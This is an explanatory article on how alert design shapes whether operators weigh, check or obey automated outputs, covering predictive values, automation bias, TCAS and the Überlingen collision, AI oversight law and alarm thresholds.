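# How alert design shapes whether operators treat AI outputs as advice or as triggers for action

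## What alerts ask of people and how people respond

An alert is a system's signal that something may need a person's attention. Cockpits, hospital wards and power stations have used alerts for decades. With AI, alerts can now also flag a shadow on a scan as a possible tumour or a shape on a camera feed as a possible intruder. The system handles some of the detection, and a person decides how to respond. The alert's design, including when it fires and how it is cleared, influences whether that person checks it, obeys it or ignores it.

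In an invented example, a model monitoring a freight depot's cameras shows the message "Person at north fence" on a guard's screen at two in the morning. The guard, Ana, opens the neighbouring camera, remembers that a track crew is working late, sees a high-visibility jacket and goes back to her paperwork. The next night, Ben gets the same message about the same crew and sends out a patrol car before checking anything else.

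Ana made *advisory use* of the output. She weighed it with what else she knew and found before deciding how to respond. Ben made *trigger use* of it. He acted without weighing other evidence, so he would also have sent the car for a fox. If the depot's owner wired the model to the gates so that a detection locked them without any human decision, that would be *automatic action*.

Ben's patrol gets there first when the person at the fence is a thief, so he is not necessarily the worse guard. A supervisor who watched the two guards only on nights when the model is right could not tell them apart, since both would end up sending the car. The difference shows on false alerts, which someone who treats alerts as triggers acts on about as often as true ones.

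### Counting right and wrong alerts

An alert that either fires or stays silent has four possible outcomes. A hit is an alert when there is a problem, and a false alarm is an alert when there is none. A miss is silence when there is a problem, and a correct rejection is silence when there is none. How often each outcome occurs depends on the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs among the cases the system examines.

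Suppose the depot's model examines 10,000 video clips, and 100 of them show an intruder, a base rate of 1%. The model flags 90% of the clips with intruders and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Intruder | No intruder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 hits | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| Silence | 10 misses | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct, here 9,405 out of 9,415, or 99.9%. Both follow from Bayes' theorem, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, point out. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

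$$PPV = \frac{H\,b}{H\,b + F\,(1-b)} \qquad NPV = \frac{(1-F)(1-b)}{(1-F)(1-b) + (1-H)\,b}$$

At a depot where intruders appear in 10% of clips, the same model produces 900 hits and 450 false alarms, so the PPV rises to 67% and the NPV falls to 98.8%. A vendor could truthfully quote a 90% hit rate to both depots, but a guard at the quiet one gets more than five false alarms for every real intruder, while a guard at the busy one gets one for every two.

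### Compliance and reliance

A guard responds to the silences as well as to the alerts. The distinction goes back to *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), an experiment in which students used a two-state warning light to help with a visual detection task modelled on the control of a production process. They adjusted partly to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to non-valid ones until the end. The results pointed to two separate kinds of trust, which Meyer developed in a later theoretical paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *Compliance* is responding to an alert as if the problem it signals were real, as Ben does when he sends the car. *Reliance* is taking no precaution while the system is silent, as he does when he reads a newspaper in front of a blank screen.

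An ideally rational operator's compliance should depend only on the PPV, and their reliance only on the NPV. At the quiet depot, such an operator would have considerable doubt about each alert and almost none about each silence.

Real operators do not keep compliance and reliance so separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students steer a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some worked alone, some had an aid that was always right, and the rest had an aid that made either many false alarms or many misses. The experimenters described these errors to them beforehand. One aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. Because it never missed a failure, its users had no reason to look at the gauge until it gave an alert. Yet they steered worse than users of the perfect aid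 even when there was no alert, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge anyway. False alarms had damaged their reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alerts. Misses seemed to damage only reliance.

The groups in that experiment were small, about eight people each, and the error rates were extreme. Wiczorek and colleagues tested milder error rates with sixty students, who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3 after seeing a red or green cue. Raising the share of correct green cues from 75% to 95% made no measurable difference to how far people followed the red ones. Raising the share of correct red cues over the same range made a large difference to how people used the green ones. The students gave the green cues no weight when 75% of red cues were correct, but did give them weight when 95% were. The experimenters had set the base rate at 50% and told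 participants after every image whether they had been right. Few operators work under either condition, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. But the same asymmetry has now appeared under quite different error rates. An alert design that tolerates false alarms therefore makes people respond less to the alerts (the familiar "cry-wolf" effect) and also stop trusting the absence of an alert, which was supposed to free them for other work.

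### Automation bias and complacency

Operators can also trust a system too much. *Complacency* is a period of reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. *Automation bias* is the tendency to make a particular decision by following an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing other information. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong alert, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because no alert came. An omission error can look the same whether it results from complacency or automation bias.

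Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), argues that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both. Operators usually have several tasks competing for their attention. If an automated aid for one task is nearly always right, their attention drifts towards the tasks that have no aid, even if they never decide to stop checking. When the aid then fails, the evidence against it may be in plain view, but an operator may skip it, read it and discount it, or look at it without taking it in. The review found that both problems affect experts as well as novices. Complacency occurred when people handled several tasks together, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals.

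In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit-like tasks with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a bank of gauges and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters told this group that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response, and for six others it gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments.

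Students using the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Those using the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

These figures circulated widely as a warning about cockpit computers, for instance in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). But the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. If people's habits stayed fixed, such an aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five. The case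 against it is that it caused mistakes that unaided students almost never made.

These students seem to have used the aid largely, but not purely, as a trigger. They obeyed 65% of its wrong directives and responded correctly to about 94% of the events it handled properly. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, users of the aid with many false alarms agreed with only 35% of its false alarms and 93% of its true ones. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the students' greater tendency to follow false prompts is what one would expect if people check less when a system is usually right. About 94% of the directives in Skitka's experiment were correct, compared with 56% of the alarms in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

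Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain the students' commission errors well, because users guessed on average that it gave correct directives about 82% of the time, well below the true figure. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This fits the attentional account, but Skitka collected these answers after the flights, and students who had relied on the aid may simply have described what they did.

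Aviation Today also describes simulated flights in which professional pilots received a false engine-fire message after experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, but later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training may still reduce it. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that teaching people about omission and commission errors cut the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. They still followed more than four in ten wrong directives, and omission errors did not fall.

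### The evidence for AI tools, and the opposite failure

Most of this research predates modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, judges that automation bias persists with the new tools. It cites findings from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that evidence from generative AI has accumulated since its January 2025 edition. It adds that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, and that researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice.

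People can also err by ignoring an output that is right. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants knew that an AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. A treatment that played on their concern for their image reduced how often they followed the recommendations by 4.5 percentage points. The answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time, and overall performance fell from about 81% to 78%. The students searching for a 3 made a similar mistake without that pressure. In every condition, they would have done better by simply following the coloured cue.

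Obeying wrong outputs and ignoring right ones are opposite errors, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. The clearest demonstration is an experiment with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses as its main example. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed participants tables from company reports with a greenhouse-gas figure supposedly from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures by hand to control the errors. Half the participants could reject a figure with one click, while the other half also had to type in the right value.

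Typing takes effort, and people who had to type accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to click. The safety report covers that finding, but the people who typed also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who clicked, and the difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for participants' characteristics and how long they took. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers, and they did better overall.

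The experiment also seems to conflict with another claim in the safety report, that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this did not meaningfully change what people did with the next seven. Three examples may be too few to form a habit, or the effect may depend on the task.

Checking figures in a table differs somewhat from answering an alarm. Accepting a wrong figure and rejecting a right one counted equally against a participant's accuracy, but at the depot, ignoring an intruder may do far more harm than sending a needless patrol, which wastes some fuel. A change to the alert could therefore make the depot much less safe without changing Ben's overall accuracy, if it led him to send fewer needless patrols but ignore more intruders.

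## Deciding whether people should weigh, check or obey an alert

Ana checked the depot's alert and Ben obeyed it. The message, "Person at north fence", didn't indicate which response the depot's owner wanted. A designer must decide whether people should weigh, check or obey an alert before choosing its threshold, sound or wording. The decision depends on how often the alert is true, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how much time and effort checking takes.

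### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an alert is true with probability *p*. Acting on a false alert costs *F* (a wasted patrol), ignoring a true one costs *M* (a burglary), and checking costs *K* whatever the guard finds. Assume for now that a check is always right and takes no time that matters, and that the correct response costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

$$\text{act} = (1-p)F \qquad \text{ignore} = pM \qquad \text{check} = K$$

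Checking is cheaper than ignoring when *K* is less than *pM*, and cheaper than acting when *K* is less than (1−*p*)*F*. It is therefore the best choice when

$$\frac{K}{M} < p < 1-\frac{K}{F}$$

Suppose *M* = 100 and *F* = 20. If *K* is 2, because the guard only has to open another camera to check, checking is the best response to any alert with a 2% to 90% chance of being true. If *K* is 10, the range shrinks to between 10% and 50%. The two limits meet when *K* reaches *FM*/(*F*+*M*), which is 16.7 here. Above that value, checking is never the best response, so the guard should act on any alert whose chance of being true is greater than *F*/(*F*+*M*), or 16.7%, and ignore the rest.

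The two depots from the previous section had the same model, but 15% of alerts were true at the quiet depot and 67% at the busy one. Their expected costs per alert are:

| Response | Quiet depot | Busy depot |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 16.9 | 6.7 |
| Ignore | 15.4 | 66.7 |
| Check, at a cost of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Check, at a cost of 10 | 10 | 10 |

If checking is easy, guards at both depots should look before sending a car. If a check costs 10, the quiet depot's guards should still look first, but the busy depot's guards should behave like Ben. A vendor who ships the same alert to both depots cannot know which response is right. If no check were available, guards at the quiet depot would do slightly better to ignore every alert, so the owner might as well switch the alerts off.

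Weighing an alert means judging it by what the operator already knows, without checking further. Ana knew about the track crew, which lowered the chance that this alert was true. Such knowledge is useful if it can push *p* past one of the limits and so change the best response. If nothing an operator could know or find out in time would change the response, asking them to weigh the alert only slows them down. That is the best argument for designing an alert as a trigger, and it holds even if the alert is usually wrong. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless response and no check is possible, acting is the better choice whenever the alert has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true.

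The model leaves out delay. A thief may get away while the guard is looking at the other camera. If a check costs 2, and the delay costs a further 20 whenever the alert is true, checking is better than acting only when the chance that the alert is true is below 45%, instead of 90%. Checks can also be wrong. If a check costs 2 and causes no delay, but wrongly clears one true alert in ten, the upper limit falls from 90% to 60%.

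Blame is harder to put into the formula, because *F* and *M* are the organisation's costs and the operator may face different consequences. A guard whose manager investigates every burglary but never counts patrols has good reason to send the car every time, while a plant operator who would have to explain a needless shutdown may reasonably wait. Operators can therefore depart from the response that is best for the organisation even when the designer has its costs right.

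### Roles in cockpits and control rooms

Aviation regulators sort alerts by urgency. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a rule for airliners from the US Federal Aviation Administration, has been in force since 2011 and sets out a hierarchy:

| Level | Crew must know | Crew must respond |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately |
| Caution | Immediately | Later |
| Advisory | Yes, but not necessarily immediately | Possibly, later |

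Every alert must also give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do, if anything. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), adds that a condition the crew does not need to know about should not produce an alert. Procedures and training normally define the corrective action, so pilots do not have to work out an alert's role when it goes off. Manufacturers may need to raise an alert's level for some phases of flight.

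For the most urgent warnings, such as windshear or approaching terrain, the guidance asks for a distinctive voice or tone and a distinctive visual message, which together should make the danger clear without the pilot looking at any other instrument. In effect, the designers have decided that a cross-check would take too long.

The rule ranks alerts only by urgency, though, not by certainty. A warning calls for an immediate response, but that response could begin with checking another gauge. The pilots in the previous section who shut down an engine after a false fire message had five other indicators of fire they could check. A designer who wants people to act on a warning without checking anything else has to tell them so separately.

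Factories and refineries start from a narrower definition. ISA-18.2, the alarm-management standard of the International Society of Automation, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that requires no response belongs in a log or on an ordinary display. The definition rules out ignoring an alarm, but it doesn't specify whether the operator should act on it or check it.

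Operators do not always agree on whether to weigh, check or obey an alarm. In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015), qualified operators from a British process plant ran simulated emergencies during refresher training and rated each alarm as needing action, needing a check, worth noting, of little use or a nuisance. Thirteen operators rated the same 28 alarms in one exercise, and six rated the same 23 in another. Their agreement was 0.175 and 0.196, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.8.

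Atkinson tested a questionnaire recommended by the industry's main guide, asking thirteen operators about 28 alarms. All thirteen said that one of the alarms needed action. For another, two said it needed action, three said it needed a check, three only noted it and five found it of little use. Atkinson concluded that the questionnaire was unreliable. Vague categories probably explain some of the disagreement. But the operators all had at least three years' experience and similar training, and they saw the alarms in the same order and context. They would probably have differed less if the plant had clearly assigned a response to each alarm.

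The uncertainty matters because engineers rely on the operator's response when they estimate how safe a plant is. In safety studies, they often assume that an operator will fail to respond properly to an alarm one time in ten, and then count the plant as ten times safer for having the alarm. According to Atkinson, they often have no real justification for the figure.

### An alert that pilots must obey

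The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is probably the best-known alert that people must treat as a trigger for action. International rules use the broader name airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). Aircraft with TCAS track each other through their transponders, the radio units that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS can issue two kinds of alert.

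A *traffic advisory* is a spoken "traffic, traffic" and a symbol on a display. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction such as "climb, climb". These instructions are always vertical, because TCAS has only very noisy data on horizontal position, as *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) explains. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate, so one pilot hears "climb" and the other "descend".

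Pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, tells them to use it to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible resolution advisory. The display doesn't show bearing precisely enough to steer by, and the aircraft a pilot spots may not be the one that set off the alert. According to the *ACAS II Bulletin* from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, pilots who are unsure should ask the controller, and they must keep to the controller's instructions in the meantime.

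By contrast, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, under the European rule reproduced in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. This applies even if a controller has told them to do something else, and they must never manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. The name is unfortunate because "advisory" is the least urgent level in the FAA's hierarchy.

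The rule exists partly because pilots have little time and rarely know anything useful that TCAS does not. It also coordinates the two pilots' actions, which the cost model above leaves out because it has only one decision-maker. Even a well-reasoned decision to descend can be fatal if the other pilot has just received an instruction to do the same.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were cruising at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working at two desks while a colleague rested, and the direct telephone lines were down. Without his knowledge, maintenance had also disabled the on-screen conflict alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision.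 *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs what followed.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; pilot complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
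| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent; controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A co-pilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight had twice pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

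Each instruction to the Tupolev was reasonable on its own. The BFU found that the controller's instruction to descend, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. But TCAS directed the Boeing to descend too. The Tupolev's crew did not really weigh the two instructions against each other, since the two pilots at the controls never discussed the conflict. They had already begun to obey the controller, whom they trusted, and he soon repeated his instruction. The investigators thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

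The rules had not settled whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operating manual banned manoeuvres opposite to a resolution advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. German law referred to TCAS "recommendations", and international procedures let pilots use their best judgement. The BFU concluded that these texts gave pilots a freedom that was incompatible with TCAS. It added that a pilot may keep the final say in principle, but has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

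TCAS could have reversed its instructions partway through, but only under strict conditions. For instance, the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending almost together. The designers had assumed that pilots would obey the instructions, and they limited reversals because frequent ones would have damaged pilots' trust.

ICAO's revised procedures explicitly gave resolution advisories priority over a controller's instructions, but kept the sentence about best judgement. Some airline manuals also remained ambiguous. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned in *SIB 2013-11R1* that crews might read them as permission to disregard a resolution advisory if they could see the other aircraft. The agency called the crew's timely response the most important single factor in how well the system works.

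### How often pilots obey

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using twelve months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, collected before October 2020. Their paper, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, appears to be the latest large measurement of pilots' responses.

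By the strict standard in industry guidance, only 37.9% of pilots were following the instruction after eight seconds. That standard is harsh because a pilot who takes the expected five seconds to react may not have time to reach the required rate of climb or descent. A second method, applied to 894 of the advisories, allowed for reaction time and for how quickly the aircraft could change its vertical speed. By that method, 55.0% were following the instruction and another 31.4% were moving the right way but too weakly. After twelve seconds, the share following the instruction was 55.1% by the strict method and 53.7% by the more lenient one.

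Pilots followed some types of instruction much more often than others. On the lenient measure, they followed about two-thirds of instructions to level off. These typically come when two aircraft are closing fast but are due to level off 1,000 feet apart anyway, so some of the pilots may have been carrying out their existing plan. Of the 270 instructions to climb or descend, which more often require a pilot to do something new, pilots properly followed fewer than a third. In about 27% of cases, the aircraft did not respond or moved the wrong way. Some of these may have been slow reactions rather than refusals, because radar is imprecise over such short periods and cannot show what a pilot was thinking.

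In a survey that EUROCONTROL ran with the airline association IATA, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries reported not following 15% of resolution advisories. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* reports that the main reason, in 45% of cases, was that the pilots had seen the other traffic. They may have been looking at the wrong aircraft, and they could not tell by looking what TCAS advisory the other crew had received, though looking out of the window probably felt like a sensible check.

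False alarms probably contribute as well. An older study cited in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* found that pilots complied only partially in 64% of cases and moved in the opposite direction in 23%, although some of those who moved the opposite way may have been flying under visual rules. The paper attributes this to frequent false alarms combined with pilots' own priorities. A pilot who has made several needless climbs has some reason to doubt the next instruction, even though a needless climb does almost no harm compared with a collision. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), it has been difficult to reduce needless alerts without making TCAS less safe, partly because the design rests on assumptions from the 1990s about aircraft and traffic.

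Disobeying an instruction does seem to reduce the vertical gap between aircraft. Among the close encounters in the radar data, the five aircraft that followed an instruction to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 393 feet. The nine that did not respond averaged 250 feet, and the one that moved the opposite way had a gap of 69 feet. These samples are tiny, but the averages for climb instructions fall in the same order.

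In a 14-day sample, 696 of 122,068 airline flights spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, set to give traffic advisories only. On that setting, it would not have given crews any avoidance instructions to obey. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had chosen the wrong setting.

Unfollowed resolution advisories remain a problem, and SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) lists them among Europe's top five operational safety hazards. Reported advisories have been more frequent in Switzerland since 2022, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from the country's aviation regulator, FOCA. Monitoring may improve, since IATA planned to add the more lenient compliance measure to its flight-data dashboard for airlines in 2025.

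TCAS offers close to the best conditions for a mandatory response. The instruction is short and specific, the rule is now clear, pilots train for it, and their own lives depend on it. If a sizeable minority of pilots still do something else, a hospital or security firm should not expect a line in a manual to make staff treat an alert as a trigger for action. Telling people that an aid is only advice does not stop them obeying it either, as the automation-bias experiments showed.

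### Where the law separates advice from decisions

Aviation law requires pilots to obey a machine, but laws that cover AI more generally tend to be written so that a person can disagree with it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. The article also requires a check for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

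An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Civil aviation equipment falls largely outside them, which avoids a conflict with rules like the one for TCAS.

Article 14 guarantees that operators can disagree with an output, but not that they will have a good reason to. A system that gives operators an override button, ten seconds and no other information could satisfy much of the article's wording and still leave them no practical choice but to accept the output. Outside biometric identification, the article does not say how easy it must be to check an output, which in the cost model determines whether checking makes sense.

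The Court of Justice of the European Union has looked instead at what people do with an output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether someone will repay a loan. It argued that it only supplied the scores and banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision under EU data protection law if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could not have got an explanation from SCHUFA, the only company able to give one.

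Under the ruling, a score's legal status depends on something close to whether it is used as a trigger. A company cannot turn a score into advice by calling it advice or by having an employee pass it on. Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects are lawful only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent, and generally require safeguards that include human intervention. The court did not say how often a bank must depart from the scores before it stops drawing strongly on them. A simple rate would be a poor test, because a bank that followed nearly every score after a real investigation would be making more of its own decisions than one that overruled a tenth of them at random.

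In the United States, whether software that makes recommendations to health professionals counts as a medical device depends largely on whether they can examine its reasoning. Some of this software is exempt if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), last revised in January 2026, also excludes software for time-critical decisions. A clinician who receives an alarm about a possible stroke may have no time to review the reasons for it, however clearly they are displayed.

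In its January revision, the FDA relaxed a different point, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An alarm that does not qualify for the exemption is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require evidence that it is safe and effective. That seems sensible for alerts that people will have to obey, because somebody should check the system beforehand if the user cannot check its output at the bedside.

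### Automating the response or keeping a person

If people must obey an alert without checking it, they may not need to be involved. Airbus equipped the A380 and A350 to fly TCAS avoidance manoeuvres automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly, as 50 Sky Shades reports. The radar measurements suggest that this fear was justified. An autopilot reacts in less than five seconds and does not confuse one set of lights with another. Where no check is possible, Manzey and colleagues advise automating the response or requiring the operator to carry it out.

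A person kept in such a position can even make matters worse. They add delay but no information, and take the blame if the outcome is bad. Their presence may also lead managers and regulators to believe that a safeguard exists.

But an automatic system acts on every false alert. If the model controlled the gates at the quiet depot, most of the times they locked would be mistakes, and one might shut a track crew inside. Automation makes most sense when a needless action does little harm and is easy to reverse. A brief climb usually meets these conditions, unlike locking a gate during a fire, because the pilot can return to the assigned altitude as soon as the conflict is over.

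Designers also have to know the exceptions in advance. Under the ICAO procedures, warnings of a stall, windshear or nearby ground take priority over a resolution advisory, so an automatic system needs reliable ways to recognise these conditions and give way to them. TCAS also suppresses resolution advisories at low altitude, which limits its use against conflicts on the runway. *AIRHILT* (2025) describes a testbed for systems that would combine camera images, radio conversations and surveillance data to flag such conflicts earlier, before a TCAS advisory is needed. People then still have time to look and talk to each other, and a controller may know about a change of plan that no sensor has detected. It therefore makes sense to treat the earlier alert as advice, even if the last one must be obeyed.

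Keeping a person is worthwhile when they can get information that the system lacks, get it soon enough to use it, and have the authority to act on it. Ana met all three conditions. If the owner took away her second camera and stopped telling guards about night work, she would have little reason to respond differently from Ben.

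## Setting the threshold for an alert

Most detection models give each case a score, and the designer chooses the threshold score at which an alert goes off. A lower threshold catches more real events but raises more false alarms. A designer can use the cost model in the previous section to work out which alerts are worth answering, but not to predict whether operators will answer them. That depends partly on how often earlier alerts were right, so moving the threshold also changes how operators behave.

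### Why rare events make most alerts false

Suppose a model examines 10,000 cases a day, and one of them is a real event. At a lenient threshold, it catches 95% of real events and wrongly flags 1% of the other cases. At a strict threshold, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.01%. Over 100 days, the two settings produce:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real events caught | 95 | 80 |
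| Real events missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| PPV | 0.9% | 44% |

The lenient setting sounds accurate, but its operators get about 100 false alarms for every true alert. Catching the last 5% of events would hardly help, because the PPV would still be only 1%. The reason is easier to see if the formula for PPV is rewritten in terms of odds, with *H* again standing for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

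$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{H}{F}$$

Before any alert, the odds that a case is a real event are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by *H*/*F*, which is 95 at the lenient threshold and 8,000 at the strict one. Since *H* cannot exceed 1, an alert is more likely to be true than false only if the model flags fewer than one in 9,999 harmless cases.

The strict setting misses four times as many events, and many real models would do worse. A common textbook assumption is that the scores of real events and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a model that catches 95% of events with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 60% if its threshold were raised until the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%. Catching 80% of events at that rate would take a better model as well as a stricter threshold.

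*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value (PPV) when the danger is rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a good warning system will mostly warn drivers about crashes that were not going to happen.

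### How people respond as the PPV changes

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond to alerts more slowly, or less often, after many false ones. Getty and colleagues measured the slowing in a laboratory. Participants did a tracking task and responded to warnings, with bonuses and penalties that rewarded both accurate tracking and quick responses. They responded quickly when the warnings' positive predictive value (PPV) was high, and mostly slowly when it was low. At middle-to-low values, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, so an average would have described neither. Their strategies were close to the best available under the experiment's payments, which suggests that people who respond slowly to a poor alarm may be putting their time to better use.

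In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called *probability matching*. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

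Matching is usually a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which alarms are true, though it may feel like a sensible compromise. If 75% are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time and ignores a quarter of the real problems. At the busy depot, where 67% of alerts are true, a guard who matched without checking would cost the owner an average of 26.7 per alert, compared with 6.7 for a guard who always sent the car.

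People do not match at every PPV. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) had 56 people order chemicals for a simulated plant. Meanwhile, a red or green light indicated whether each container of finished product was faulty. Participants could repair a container or let it pass, but they could not check whether the light was right. The detector had the same hit and false-alarm rates in all five groups. Only the share of faulty containers differed, so the groups' PPVs were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

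The groups for whom 70% or 90% of alarms were true responded to more than 90% of them. The groups with lower percentages responded to roughly the share of alarms they believed to be true, and the response rate rose sharply between the 50% and 70% groups. A right decision gained as many points as a wrong one lost, so repairing was the better choice whenever more than half the alarms were true. The top two groups were therefore right to use the alarm as a trigger, even though up to three in ten of their repairs were unnecessary. The 10% and 30% groups would have scored more by ignoring every alarm.

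The switch to near-total compliance would probably come at a different PPV if misses did more harm than false alarms, or if people could check whether an alarm was correct. But the experiment suggests that operators respond to the PPV they have experienced rather than the specified one. Participants learned the PPV from 100 practice containers with feedback. They overestimated the lowest PPV and underestimated the two highest, but their estimates predicted their responses better than their stated trust did. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 50%, where the alarm was hardest to predict, and somewhat higher at 10%, where it was nearly always wrong. Surveying staff about their trust in an alert may therefore reveal little about whether they respond to it.

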